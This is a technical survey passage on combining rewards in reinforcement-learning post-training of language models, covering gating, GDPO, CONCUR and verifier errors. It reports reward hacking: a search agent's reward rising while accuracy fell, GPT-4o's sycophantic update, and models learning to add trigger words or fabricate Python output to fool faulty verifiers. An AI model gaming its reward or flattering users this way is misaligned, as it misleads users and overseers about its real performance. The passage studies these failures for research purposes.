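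In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) got better results with a gentler adaptive penalty. They trained a 15-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, instruction following and function calling. Their fixed penalty starts at 14,000 tokens and grows to a full point at the 16,000-token limit. The difficulty-aware version multiplies the penalty on a correct answer by the group's solve rate. If only one attempt in eight succeeded, a correct answer of 15,000 tokens loses about 0.06 under this version, compared with 0.5 under the fixed penalty.

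With the fixed penalty, accuracy on AIME 2025 went from 73.3% to 71.7%, and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 76.4% to 75.6%. It was flat on graduate-level science questions and rose from 61.4% to 67.7% on programming. The AIME drop is tiny, about half a problem out of 30. The difficulty-aware penalty reached 78.3% on AIME with only 2% more tokens than the fixed one, which makes the fixed penalty's result a shortfall of 6.6 points relative to a milder penalty. (There was no run without any length penalty.)

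Pardinas and colleagues also split the AIME problems by how often the model with the fixed penalty solved them:

| Solve rate with the fixed penalty | Problems | Accuracy, fixed penalty | Accuracy, difficulty-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 6 | 10% | 22% |
| 25% to 50% | 1 | 30% | 80% |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 60% | 88% |
| 75% or more | 19 | 96% | 94% |

When each row is weighted by its number of problems, the five problems in the middle rows added about 5.4 points to the overall gain, and the six hardest, which the paper emphasises, added about 2.4. The easiest problems reduced the gain by 1.3 points. This fits the finding that partly solvable questions are the most sensitive, but the support is weak because there are so few problems. The grouping also favours the difficulty-aware model, because a problem on which the fixed-penalty model was unlucky lands in a low row, where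 almost any second model would look better.

### Rewards for grounding and tool use

The clearest example of total reward rising while accuracy fell comes from one practitioner's account of training a search agent. In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. The main reward was F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer. Verma added a reward for grounding, meaning that the retrieved text supports the answer, and subtracted penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. The grounding reward and the penalties applied whether or not the answer was right.

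At step 500, the agent gave an exactly matching answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 its training score had climbed to around 0.50, with grounding at about 88%, but exact matches were down to 19.9%. Around step 1,302 the run collapsed into overlong, truncated output. Verma doubled the length limit and the collapse came back, which led to the conclusion that the structure of the reward was at fault. (The text dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but the figures show it by step 1,000.)

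Verma calls this reward hacking. It was hacking in the narrower sense if F1 kept rising while the answers got worse, but only a drop in performance if F1 fell along with exact matches. The account has no separate F1 curve, so we can't tell which happened.

It also does not break accuracy down by question type for this run. At step 1,000 the agent was making about one search per question, although the text describes it as learning to search a lot. Both search penalties favour a single search, while questions that combine several facts can need two or three. Verma had earlier raised accuracy on such questions by about 15 points just by allowing more turns. If the agent had learned to stop after one search, accuracy may have fallen most on these questions.

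The size of the drop is also uncertain. Verma reports that two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, but does not resolve the discrepancy. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the seven-point drop in this run.

The agent did worse without the added rewards. When Verma trained it on F1 alone, it issued many redundant searches without becoming more accurate, and the run collapsed by about step 600. The penalty on searches may have lowered accuracy on some questions, but it also prevented these redundant searches. Again, the account gives no accuracy by type of question.

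### Giving one score more weight

When an added reward hurts a quality that matters, giving that quality more weight can backfire, as Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) found in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams in a standard notation. Software scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (whether it follows the notation's rules), readability, and meaning (how closely it matches a reference diagram). An output that could not be turned into a valid diagram received −1.

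One run weighted all three scores equally. Each of three other runs gave a different score a weight of 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each. The table shows each score before reinforcement learning, after the equal-weight run, and after the run that weighted it most.

| Score | Llama: before | Equal weights | More weight | Qwen: before | Equal weights | More weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.824 | 0.926 | 0.662 | 0.869 | 0.888 | 0.881 |
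| Readability | 0.794 | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.807 | 0.923 | 0.946 |
| Meaning | 0.561 | 0.594 | 0.564 | 0.595 | 0.567 | 0.548 |

For Llama, each score ended lower when it was given extra weight than when all scores were weighted equally. Qwen's results were mixed. Extra weight raised its readability score, which contradicts the paper's summary that emphasising a dimension fails to improve it.

If an invalid output counts as zero, Llama's syntax score rose from 0.28 to 0.52 after reinforcement learning. The average over valid diagrams alone fell from 0.824 to 0.662, but Llama produced a valid diagram for only 36 of the 105 test descriptions before training and for 82 afterwards. With equal weights, the first score reached 0.90, so by this measure the extra weight made the gain much smaller but did not push the score below its starting value.

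The weighting alone may not have caused the result. Rombach and colleagues ran two mathematically identical versions of the equal-weight reward, and Llama's syntax scores were 0.926 and 0.869. When they skipped the usual supervised training beforehand, one of the equal-weight runs ended with scores of 0.664, 0.885 and 0.546, almost the same as the 0.662, 0.884 and 0.551 from the run that emphasised syntax. Both runs may have settled into the same poor way of drawing diagrams, with the weights affecting only how likely that was. The paper's significance tests don't rule this out, because they measure variation between test descriptions, not between repeated training runs.

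Qwen showed a more familiar trade-off when invalid outputs earned 0 instead of −1. Its readability rose to 0.964, but its syntax score fell to 0.750, well below both the equal-weight run and the starting model. This, too, is an average over valid diagrams. The paper does not report these scores by type of process, so we can't tell whether the losses were concentrated in, say, descriptions with many branches.

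### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

Added rewards have also caused trouble in a widely used model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

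OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company's early assessment was that user ratings can favour agreeable responses, and that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

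The covariance condition suggests that a thumbs-up reward would do most harm when a user is wrong or about to do something rash, because the reply that earns a thumbs-up is then more likely to be a bad one. Agreeing with a user who is right is usually both accurate and popular. This is an inference, since OpenAI published no scores for either kind of conversation and did not give its reward weights.

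For the same reason, nobody outside the company can tell whether this was a fall, a shortfall or reward hacking. OpenAI's own tests before release would not have settled the question. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

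## Can rewards be combined so that the main one keeps priority?

Developers who add a reward for brevity or tool use usually want it to count only where it doesn't reduce accuracy. A small weight doesn't achieve this, because GRPO can turn even a tiny bonus into full-sized advantages. In 2026, several research groups proposed other ways to combine rewards. The best ones give the primary reward priority within a group of responses and recover much of the accuracy lost to added rewards. None guarantees that accuracy won't drop in some contexts.

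### Standardising each reward separately

GRPO adds up the weighted rewards and then standardises the sum. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this loses information. Take two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other an advantage of 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, standardises first and adds afterwards:

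GRPO: advantage = standardised (r₁ + w·r₂)

GDPO: score = standardised r₁ + w × standardised r₂

A response with both rewards now scores 1.41, and a response with only one scores 0.71. GDPO then rescales all the scores in a batch together, which changes their size but not their signs.

This changes the covariance condition. Under GRPO the old condition still holds for a large group, since dividing the sum by one number doesn't alter the direction of the update. Under GDPO, the average primary reward changes at a rate proportional to

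Cov(r₁/σ₁ + w·r₂/σ₂, r₁) = σ₁ × (1 + w·ρ)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards, and ρ is their correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. The primary reward falls only if w·ρ is below −1. This can't happen with one auxiliary reward and a weight w of 1 or less, however badly the two rewards conflict.

On the hard arithmetic questions, the correlation between searching and being right is −0.61, so accuracy falls only if the weight exceeds about 1.63. This is close to the GRPO threshold of 1.6 because searching and correctness vary by similar amounts on these questions. GDPO makes a bigger difference when the rewards have different scales. Raising the reward for a search from 2 points to 20 would have no effect under GDPO, because the standard deviation grows with the reward.

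The protection weakens with more auxiliary rewards, because their effects add up. Two auxiliary rewards, each with a weight of 1 and a correlation of −0.6 with the primary reward, are enough to lower the primary reward.

GDPO also depends on training being able to favour correct responses directly. On ordinary arithmetic, where the assistant controls only whether it searches, both standard deviations start at 0.4. A search therefore loses 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5 in standardised correctness and gains w ÷ 0.4 = 2.5w from the bonus, so any weight above 0.2 favours searching, as before. Later in training, GDPO strengthens the incentive to search. Once the assistant searches 95% of the time, the bonus hardly varies, and dividing by its small standard deviation enlarges it. A weight of 0.3 then acts like a raw bonus of about 0.66.

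Liu, Dong and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The smallest model received nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward dropped. Correctness then recovered and kept rising under GDPO, but under GRPO it recovered less and began to decline again after about 400 steps.

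On the AIME competition, all three models ended less accurate than they started under both methods. Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 63.7% to 56.9% with GDPO and to 54.6% with GRPO. With both weights at 1, the simple condition would rule out a drop in accuracy under GDPO. Accuracy probably fell because a model learns to shorten its responses much faster than it learns to solve hard problems in fewer tokens. Training also cut responses off at 8,000 tokens, so longer solutions could not earn the correctness reward.

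Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly made the model exceed it more often.

Verma had less success standardising reward components separately for the search agent from the previous section. Verma's method is also called GDPO but has a different design, and it standardises five components of the agent's reward. All four variants did worse than a single gated sum. Verma blames correlations between the components. A thorough search tends to improve the answer but also raises the cost penalty, so the separate signals partly cancel. The formula above supports this explanation for the cost penalty, but components that rise together, such as accuracy and grounding, should reinforce each other. One variant crashed and another ran out of memory, so these runs are weak evidence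 against the method.

### What a gate adds

A *gate* lets an auxiliary reward count in full only if the primary reward reaches a threshold. In the length experiments, a response received the reward for being short only if its answer was correct.

If the primary reward is 0 or 1, a gate reverses any harmful covariance. The gated bonus equals r₁·r₂, and if a share p of the answers is correct, then

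Cov(r₁, r₁·r₂) = (average of r₁·r₂) × (1 − p)

This covariance is never negative. On hard arithmetic, 5% of responses are both correct and include a search, so the covariance is 0.05 × 0.6 = +0.03 with the gate, compared with −0.15 without it. With a bonus of 2, accuracy now rises at a rate of 0.24 + 0.06 = +0.30, whereas it fell without the gate.

The next table shows what a gate did for the 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-7B. All figures are percentages.

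| Measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO with gate | GDPO with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 | 53.3 | 57.7 |
| AMC accuracy | 82.9 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 82.9 | 85.9 |
| OlympiadBench accuracy | 58.2 | 60.2 | 59.7 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| MATH accuracy | 93.6 | 94.1 | 93.9 | 93.2 | 93.9 |
| AIME responses over 4,000 tokens | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 29.2 | 12.3 |

GDPO gained 2.3 points on AIME with the gate, whereas it lost 2.3 without it. That 4.6-point difference is about one and a half problems out of 30, though each problem's score averages 16 attempts. The gate also raised the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO with a gate still ended two points below the starting model.

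A gate may not protect the main reward if the policy can trade some of its chance of success for a better auxiliary score. On ordinary arithmetic, searching with a gated bonus of w earns 0.64 × (1 + w) on average, and answering directly earns 0.84. Searching therefore earns more once the bonus exceeds 0.31, compared with 0.2 without the gate, so a gated bonus of 0.4 would still lower accuracy. The length penalties in the previous section often lowered accuracy on partly solvable problems in this way, since several of them applied only to correct answers.

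When the primary reward is graded, a gate can still let a weaker response win on its auxiliary score. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that a response passes if its primary reward is at least 0.5. A passing response keeps its auxiliary score, and a failing one can't earn more from the auxiliary reward than from the primary. Suppose one essay meets 90% of the marking criteria and has a length score of 0.2, while another meets 60% and has a length score of 1. Both pass, so the weaker essay gets the higher total reward, 1.6 compared with 1.1.

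The strangest results occur at the ceiling, where responses have the highest possible primary reward. In a group of eight correct answers, seven might have the same length score while the eighth scores 0.01 less. Correctness is the same for all eight, so it contributes nothing. The eighth answer is 7/8 × 0.01 below the mean length score, and the standard deviation is 0.01 ÷ √8, so GDPO gives it a normalized score of −7 ÷ √8 ≈ −2.47. The 0.01 cancels, so a gap of 0.5 would produce the same normalized score.

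In a group where four correct answers earn the full length reward and four wrong ones earn nothing, each wrong answer scores about −0.94 for correctness and −0.94 for length, or −1.87 in total. A correct answer that is a few tokens too long can therefore score lower than a wrong one.

### Making the auxiliary follow the primary

CONCUR closes both gaps by changing the auxiliary scores before adding them to the primary. It keeps GDPO's standardisation and the gate. It also imposes two conditions on each gated auxiliary score within a group. Under the *order constraint*, a response with a higher primary reward can't receive a lower auxiliary score. Under the *ceiling constraint*, all responses with the maximum primary reward receive the same auxiliary score.

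Many sets of scores satisfy these conditions, so CONCUR picks the set closest to the original scores, measured by the sum of squared differences (a projection). It first averages the scores at the ceiling, then sorts the responses by primary reward and averages the scores of neighbours that are out of order, repeating until none are. The table shows this for an invented group of four essays.

| Essay | Criteria met | Length score | Standardised | After averaging at the ceiling | After fixing the order |
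|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.8 | +0.44 | +0.44 | −0.44 |
| B | 80% | 0.2 | −1.32 | −1.32 | −0.44 |
| C | 100% | 0.6 | −0.15 | +0.44 | +0.44 |
| D | 100% | 1.0 | +1.02 | +0.44 | +0.44 |

Essays C and D both meet every criterion, so each gets the average of their two length scores. Essay A is worse than B but had the better length score, so A and B also each get the average of their two scores. The length reward no longer favours A over B or D over C, but it still favours the two best essays, C and D, over A and B.

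For tasks with only right and wrong answers, the order constraint adds nothing to the gate, and only the ceiling constraint has a further effect. Every correct answer in a group gets the same score, so a search or a short response helps only by making the answer more likely to be right. The auxiliary reward only strengthens the update, by a factor between 1 and 2 depending on the group. This protects accuracy, but the length reward barely teaches the model to be brief.

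### How much accuracy CONCUR recovered

Leng and colleagues trained three models on equal shares of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Each task had a gated length reward, and writing also had a gated score from a reward model, which is trained to predict how much people would like a response. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 512 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. They tested the models on 15 benchmarks.

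The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base. CONCUR-T, the recommended version, always applies the ceiling constraint. The column "GDPO, primary only" shows a run in which every gated auxiliary had a weight of zero.

| Benchmarks | Before | GDPO | GDPO, primary only | CONCUR-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.2 | 41.3 | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 44.6 | 59.0 | 60.9 | 59.1 |
| Instruction following | 29.7 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
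| Writing | 33.9 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 68.6 |
| All 15 | 34.5 | 54.3 | 56.7 | 58.7 |

Removing the auxiliary rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered the writing score by 5.3. CONCUR-T kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and also improved writing. Its overall average was more than four points above GDPO's on all three models.

On mathematics, GDPO with its auxiliary rewards still scored nine points above the untrained model, so those rewards reduced the gain in accuracy but did not reverse it. The same was true of the other two models.

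OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT's instruction-following score did fall with GDPO, from 57.5 to 55.7. Its scores rose on two of the three benchmarks, but its accuracy on GuideBench, which tests whether a model follows the guidelines of a particular field, fell from 61.4% to 50.9%. GuideBench accuracy still fell with CONCUR-T, to 58.5%, so a conflict between the gated length reward and the primary reward is unlikely to be the only cause.

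A third version, with only the order constraint, raised writing scores by at least 4.5 points over GDPO on every model. Adding the ceiling constraint then raised mathematics scores by at least 6.6 points. By the end of training with GDPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, 16% of the mathematics groups that contributed to the update consisted entirely of correct answers, so only the length reward ranked them. Simply halving the auxiliary weights brought the mathematics score to 43.3, far short of CONCUR-T's.

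CONCUR-A, an adaptive version, lifts the ceiling constraint if, among passing responses so far, an auxiliary reward has agreed with the primary more often than it has contradicted it. It averaged within one point of CONCUR-T, but on Qwen3-8B-Base it lost 2.4 points on programming, where the agreement was barely above zero.

The gains have limits. On mathematics, correct answers became less brief, as measured by the length reward, though the change was smaller than in the run without auxiliaries. On OLMo, the run without auxiliaries still beat CONCUR at both mathematics and programming. The improvement in writing was also smaller when a judge not used in training scored the responses.

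### Changing the weights during training

Some developers prefer to keep the simple sum and adjust its weights as training proceeds. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, do this with a method called SA-MRPO, which shrinks the weight of any reward that is already close to its maximum:

adjusted weight = w × (1 − s)^γ

The saturation s is the batch's average reward as a fraction of the possible range, and γ controls how strongly saturation lowers a reward's weight. If the length reward is at 95% of its maximum and correctness is at 50%, then with γ = 0.75 their weights become about 0.11 and 0.59, so length has less than a fifth of the weight of correctness.

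The rule treats main and added rewards alike, so it can also give an added reward more weight than the main one. If accuracy is 90% and the assistant searches 30% of the time, the search bonus ends up with 4.3 times the weight of correctness. Accuracy then falls if the correlation between the two rewards is below about −0.23. Saturation is also averaged over the batch, so arithmetic and news questions get the same weights even if only one type is close to its maximum. The paper acknowledges that the method has no constraint to preserve rewards the policy has already learned to earn.

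Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on correctness and length, with a length reward that dropped to zero between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Benchmark | Before | GDPO | SA-MRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 28.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 62.6 | 51.4 | 65.1 |
| MATH500 | 60.0 | 70.9 | 77.0 |
| Minerva | 18.4 | 25.7 | 29.2 |
| Average | 47.8 | 42.6 | 49.9 |

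With SA-MRPO, the average rose by two points while accuracy on AIME fell by almost 22 points. The size of that fall is doubtful. The test cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, and Liu, Dong and colleagues found that what appears to be the same model exceeded 4,000 tokens on 85.6% of its AIME responses, so a starting accuracy of 50% under that limit is surprisingly high. No run used correctness alone, so we also can't tell from the table how much of the fall came from the length reward.

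In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjust weights by a different rule. They set a target for each reward, then raise the reward's weight when its batch average is below the target and lower it when the average is above. They used this rule to train a 14-billion-parameter model that judges other models' answers. On the RewardBench test, adaptive weights raised the model's accuracy from 87.5% to 90.0% under GRPO and from 89.7% to 91.3% under GDPO.

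The judge had scored 89.5% on that test before reinforcement learning, so GRPO with fixed weights lowered its accuracy by two points. Its score on a second test, RM-Bench, rose from 83.8% to 84.0%. Adaptive weights prevented the two-point drop in this case, but the rule does not guarantee that they will in others.

### Dropping responses that send mixed signals

*GD²PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from GDPO's separate scores and discards any response that is above average on one reward and below average on another. It also gives less weight to questions that lose many responses this way. A second version of the filter discards a response only if its scores largely cancel each other out.

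The strict filter can discard much of the training data. On hard arithmetic, it would remove 80% of the responses: every correct answer without a search and every wrong answer with one. The assistant would then learn nothing from most of its correct answers.

The filter also does not solve the ceiling problem. It treats a score of zero as neutral, so when all eight answers are correct, none counts as conflicting and only the auxiliary reward ranks them.

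In tests on tool calling, the strict filter raised accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points over the better of GRPO and GDPO. The standard deviations over five runs ranged from 1.6 to 5 points, so these gains could be due to chance. When Leng and colleagues compared the methods, the strict filter's overall average was slightly lower than GDPO's on both Qwen models and 1.8 points higher on OLMo.

### Combining gradients instead of scores

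Another approach is to compute a separate gradient for each reward and check whether they conflict before adding them. In 2018, before this kind of language-model training existed, Du and colleagues proposed using an auxiliary gradient only to the extent that it points in a similar direction to the main one.

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, apply a version of this to reinforcement learning. Suppose the primary gradient is (1, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is (−2, 1). Their sum is (−1, 1), which would lower the primary reward. ORPG removes the part of the auxiliary gradient that opposes the primary, leaving (0, 1), and the new sum is (1, 1). In general, with gₚ for the primary gradient and gₐ for the auxiliary:

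new gₐ = gₐ − (gₚ·gₐ ÷ |gₚ|²) × gₚ

If the gradients do not conflict, ORPG instead moderates whichever is much larger, so that it doesn't dominate the sum.

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with rewards for correctness and for keeping to a 4,000-token length limit. The untrained model averaged about 65.6% on five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO lowered the average to between 59.4% and 60.7%, a drop larger than the variation between the three training runs of each method. ORPG reached 66.7% and shortened responses by 19%, though the other methods shortened them much more.

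The projection accounts for only a small part of ORPG's advantage. Without it, accuracy was 1.2 points lower but still about the same as the model's starting accuracy. ORPG also compares lengths only among correct answers, while GRPO and GDPO reward short wrong answers too. That difference and the handling of compatible gradients probably matter more than the projection.

### Setting limits on averages

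Constrained methods don't add the second reward with a fixed weight at all. They maximise one quantity while holding another within a limit:

maximise: average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the multiplier λ automatically grows while the policy violates the limit and shrinks once the policy meets it, so training can then focus on the reward.

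The constrained quantity has priority over the one being maximised. If a developer maximises accuracy and limits length, the multiplier on the length penalty keeps growing until responses are short enough, even if accuracy falls. To protect accuracy, the developer has to reward brevity or searching instead, and require accuracy to stay above some level.

Even then, the limit applies to an average. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) gives the standard form, in which each limit bounds an expected cost. If the developers had required the search assistant's average accuracy to stay at or above its initial level, the version trained with the 0.3 search bonus would have met that requirement throughout, even as it got worse at arithmetic.

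### Why no method covers every context

The table lists what each method ensures and for what.

| Method | What it ensures | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Gate with right-or-wrong primary | A wrong answer never outscores a correct one | Two responses in a group |
| CONCUR, if every auxiliary is gated | A response with a lower primary reward never outscores one with a higher | Two responses in a group |
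| GDPO, one auxiliary with weight up to 1 | Scores don't correlate negatively with the primary reward | One group |
| GD²PO, strict filter | Scores don't correlate negatively with the primary reward | One group |
| ORPG | A small enough step along the combined gradient doesn't lower the primary objective | Average over a batch |
| Constraints | The constrained quantity meets its limit if training succeeds | Average over all inputs |
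| Adaptive weights | Nothing about the primary reward | – |

The entry for GD²PO follows from its filter. For every response that passes, the total and primary scores have the same sign or at least one is zero, so the two scores can't be negatively correlated.

These guarantees concern scores or gradients, and accuracy in a context can fall even if they hold. Leng and colleagues say that CONCUR controls how training assigns credit within a group but not the expected primary reward after the update. One reason is that all questions share the same model weights.

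Following a gradient averaged over a batch can also make the policy worse on some inputs, even without an auxiliary reward. Suppose the search assistant can't tell news from arithmetic and must search equally often on both. Searching helps on news more than it hurts on arithmetic, so with equal numbers of questions the primary gradient favours more searching. ORPG would protect that gradient, and the assistant would get worse at arithmetic.

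A developer who suspects that arithmetic is at risk can set a separate minimum for it, such as 80% accuracy on arithmetic questions. This protects overall accuracy on arithmetic, but not accuracy on any particular kind of arithmetic question or in contexts the developer didn't think to list.

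## What happens when the main reward is wrong on some inputs?

In the examples so far, the checker made no mistakes, and accuracy fell because other rewards outweighed correctness. When the checker misjudges some answers, the policy can earn more of the primary reward while its true performance falls. The damage depends mostly on which answers the checker misjudges, rather than how many.

### How verifier errors can reverse learning

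A *verifier*, the program or model that decides whether a response counts as correct, can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*). Its false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct answers it accepts. Youden's index is the difference between the two:

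J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

Rad and colleagues use J to predict the direction of training. They assume that errors are random, so every correct answer is accepted with probability TPR and every wrong one with probability FPR. These probabilities are also the average rewards, so the expected advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore makes correct answers more likely if J is positive and wrong answers more likely if J is negative. The paper calls the second case "anti-learning".

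The covariance condition gives the same result. If a fraction a of the answers is correct, the covariance between the recorded reward and true correctness is J × a × (1 − a), which has the same sign as J.

In this model, verifier errors only slow training down as long as J is positive. With a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier but reaches the same accuracy. A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't change whether accuracy rises or falls. When J is negative, the penalty stops the fall somewhere between the starting accuracy and zero.

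Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems. They used unit tests as the correct verifier and randomly flipped the results at fixed rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs after 1,410 steps.

| J | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
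|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, barely moved when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. The two rows with a J of 0.3 have different results because σ differs. At the starting accuracy, accepting 70% of wrong answers gives a σ of about 0.44 and rejecting 70% of correct ones gives about 0.19, so the advantage gap is less than half as large in the first case.

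The collapse is much larger than the theory predicts. At the starting accuracy, a J of −0.1 should have less than a tenth of the effect of a perfect verifier, yet it eliminated almost all correct answers in the time a perfect verifier took to add eight points. Rad and colleagues suggest that truncation may explain part of this. A deteriorating model may write longer responses, and the training software gives zero reward to any that exceed the length limit. This adds false negatives and lowers J further. The experiment included only one negative value of J.

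In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues describe how OpenAI accidentally reversed a reward completely. They were training GPT-2 to write text that human raters liked when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, because it would also have rewarded the model for drifting away from natural language. But the same bug flipped the sign of the drift penalty as well, so the two flips cancelled and the penalty still worked. The model therefore learned to write fluent text with negative sentiment. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

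### A negative J hidden in the average

A verifier can be reliable overall and still have a negative J in one context. Suppose 10% of the search assistant's questions concern facts that have changed since the developers wrote the answer key. On these questions, the verifier accepts 30% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones, so J is −0.2. On the other questions, it accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.8. If correct answers are equally common in both contexts, the pooled J is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.70.

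The next table shows both contexts over three units of time in the replicator flow, assuming that training on one context does not affect the other.

| Questions | J at the start | Recorded score before | Recorded score after | True accuracy before | True accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged facts | 0.8 | 50% | 83% | 50% | 92% |
| Changed facts | −0.2 | 40% | 43% | 50% | 35% |
| All | 0.70 | 49% | 79% | 50% | 86% |

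Every recorded score rises, including the score on questions about changed facts, where true accuracy falls by 15 points. So reporting the recorded scores separately for each context would not reveal the problem. To detect it, the developers would need correct verdicts on some of those questions.

If correct answers are more common in some contexts than in others, the pooled J can be even more misleading. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer to easy questions and rejects every answer to hard ones. If half the questions are easy, and the policy gets 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right, the verifier accepts 90% of all correct answers and 10% of all wrong ones. The pooled J is 0.8, but the policy learns nothing, because all answers to the same question receive the same score.

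### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied systematic verifier errors, which depend on what the response contains. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid these by changing how it words its answers, which it can't do with random errors. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run took up to 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four responses per question. They planted a different error in the verifier for each run and tracked true accuracy with a correct verifier.

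The table shows accuracy in per cent on 500 new questions.

| Planted error | Qwen3 | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No error | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
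| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. In one extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Accuracy improved after Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo3 learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Such workarounds are possible only if some correct answers can still earn the reward. If a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the policy gets no useful signal there.

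Systematic false positives did more harm. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, nearly every response earned the reward by about step 50, so responses within each group had equal scores and learning stalled. With the keyword "Certainly", the models added the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly, but with the keyword "python", they wrote Python-like code, which they couldn't run, and made up its output. In one example, the true answer was 79.637 and the response gave about −33.05.

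Youden's index (J) does not predict this collapse. A verifier whose only errors are false positives accepts every correct answer, so J is 1 − FPR and can't be negative. Accuracy can still fall, as it did on arithmetic with a small search bonus, because a policy can learn to write code much more easily than it can learn to answer correctly. At the start, responses containing "python" always earned the reward, while others earned it only about 20% of the time.

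### Predicting which errors cause a collapse

Egashira and colleagues measure how a trigger relates to correctness with the *conditional advantage*:

C(t) = (1 ÷ |Sₜ|) × Σ A*(y), summed over every response y in Sₜ

Sₜ is the set of sampled responses that contain the trigger t, |Sₜ| is its size, and A*(y) is the advantage a correct verifier would give y. In a group of four with one correct answer, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. If the trigger appears in the correct answer and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58) ÷ 2 ≈ +0.58. If it appears in two wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58. A negative value means that responses with the trigger tend to be worse than average.

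To test this measure, they used 51 different three-word phrases as triggers and trained OLMo3 once with each. These four runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Share of responses at the start | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
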